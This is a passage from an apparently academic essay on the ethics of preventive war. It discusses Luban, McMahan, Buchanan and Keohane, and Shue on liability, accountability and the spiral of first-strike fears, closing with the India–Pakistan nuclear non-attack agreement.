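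The state two years from a bomb might fall under the exception if its record and ideology were bad enough. Even then, only the threatened neighbour would be allowed to attack. Luban thinks Iran or Israel might have had a case for attacking an Iraq that was building nuclear weapons, but not the United States or Britain. This limits the number of permitted wars, but the only state allowed to attack may be too weak to succeed. The United States, for example, could reach the halls at Fordow that Israel could not.

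### Who would be killed

Walzer and Luban mostly ask when a state may attack. McMahan also asks what people in the target state have done to lose their right not to be killed. He argues that people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat are liable to attack, meaning that attacking them does not wrong them.

McMahan compares two imaginary cases. In one, you are about to be temporarily paralysed, and an enemy has written detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police do not believe you, and you have no other protection. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy first, because he has made himself responsible for the danger. In the other, a five-year-old boy has genes that make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. It might be right to confine him for life, but he has done nothing wrong, so it would still be an injustice to him and he would be owed compensation.

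A government that is secretly building a bomb in order to attack its neighbour resembles the plotter. McMahan also thinks that an illegal weapons programme that creates a risk of unjust attack might make a state liable. But most of the people who die in a preventive war are more like the boy. Conscripts may know nothing of the plan, and if the bomb is two years away, some will have left the army before it exists. Soldiers who enlisted bear more responsibility, though McMahan thinks even this is debatable. His principle would make it easier to justify attacking scientists who knowingly build a weapon for aggression than attacking either group of soldiers.

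McMahan finds raids easier to defend than wars. He makes a strong case for Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but he wrongly says that nobody died in it. The raid killed eleven people. Their deaths don't refute his argument, but they make the raid harder to justify than he suggests.

For McMahan, a favourable expected value is necessary to justify an attack when most of the victims are innocent, but it is far from sufficient. Killing 20 million people to avert 21 million expected deaths would have a favourable expected value, but it would fail his test, which allows such killing only if the consequences of not attacking would be disastrous by comparison. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, he makes a related complaint about proposals for new laws on preventive war. He welcomes better rules and institutions, but objects that they can leave out whether the people attacked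 are responsible for the threat.

### Making attackers answer for their claims

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane think the main problem is that governments face too few consequences for being wrong. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they propose that a state wanting to attack should present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation afterwards. If the investigators found that the danger had not been real, the attacker would face penalties, such as paying compensation. Members that had blocked a justified attack would also be held accountable. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies under similar rules.

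The neighbour in the two-year case could use this procedure, because it has time. It would have to convince governments with less reason to be afraid, however strongly its own calculation favoured an attack. Such a procedure might have exposed how weak the evidence about Iraq's aluminium tubes was. The just war theorist John Lango notes that the proposal includes the traditional principles of just war but does not work out how to formulate them.

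The larger difficulty is that the investigators could establish whether a weapons programme existed, but not whether the rival would ever have used its bomb, and much of the case for attacking depends on that. It is also hard to see who would collect penalties from the United States. A public hearing would also give the target months to move its uranium.

### If one state may strike, so may its rivals

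Suppose each of two rivals would lose 100 if the other struck first, 30 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. Each does better to wait if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 30 per cent. When both expect the other to obey a ban on striking first, they might put that chance at 5 per cent, so the expected loss is 5 from waiting and 30 from striking.

If the rule permits preventive attacks, each state has more reason to fear the other, and each knows that the other has more reason to fear it. If these worries push both estimates above 30 per cent, both states will want to strike first, although neither wanted a war. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral during the Cold War. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, uses it against the Bush doctrine, arguing that waiting is safer for everyone under a ban than under a rule that permits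 attack.

A state without a bomb usually cannot strike a nuclear rival first, but it can speed up its own weapons programme. If it faces a 20 per cent chance of attack each year until it has a weapon, finishing in one year instead of two cuts the total risk from 36 per cent to 20 per cent. It can also build its facilities deeper underground and keep inspectors out. The threat of attack will still discourage some governments from starting a programme.

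Supporters of preventive war can answer that only states facing an unjust threat would have this right, which in principle removes the symmetry. But as McMahan points out, most people believe that their own country's threats are just. He adds that the Bush administration's main charges against Iraq (weapons of mass destruction, recent wars and hostile talk) also applied to the United States. Luban's exception has a similar weakness, because the state that feels threatened decides who counts as a rogue. Iran could now cite two attacks in nine months as evidence of its enemies' record.

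Shue made an exception for threats against an enemy already determined to attack regardless, because they give it no new reason to do so. But such threats must be aimed precisely, because any other government that feels threatened has a new reason to arm or attack. He doubted that any government then in power was so committed to attacking the United States, and he thought intelligence was rarely good enough to tell whether one was.

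In the 1980s, India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other's nuclear sites. A general right of preventive war would have allowed both attacks. Instead, the two governments signed an agreement in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992.
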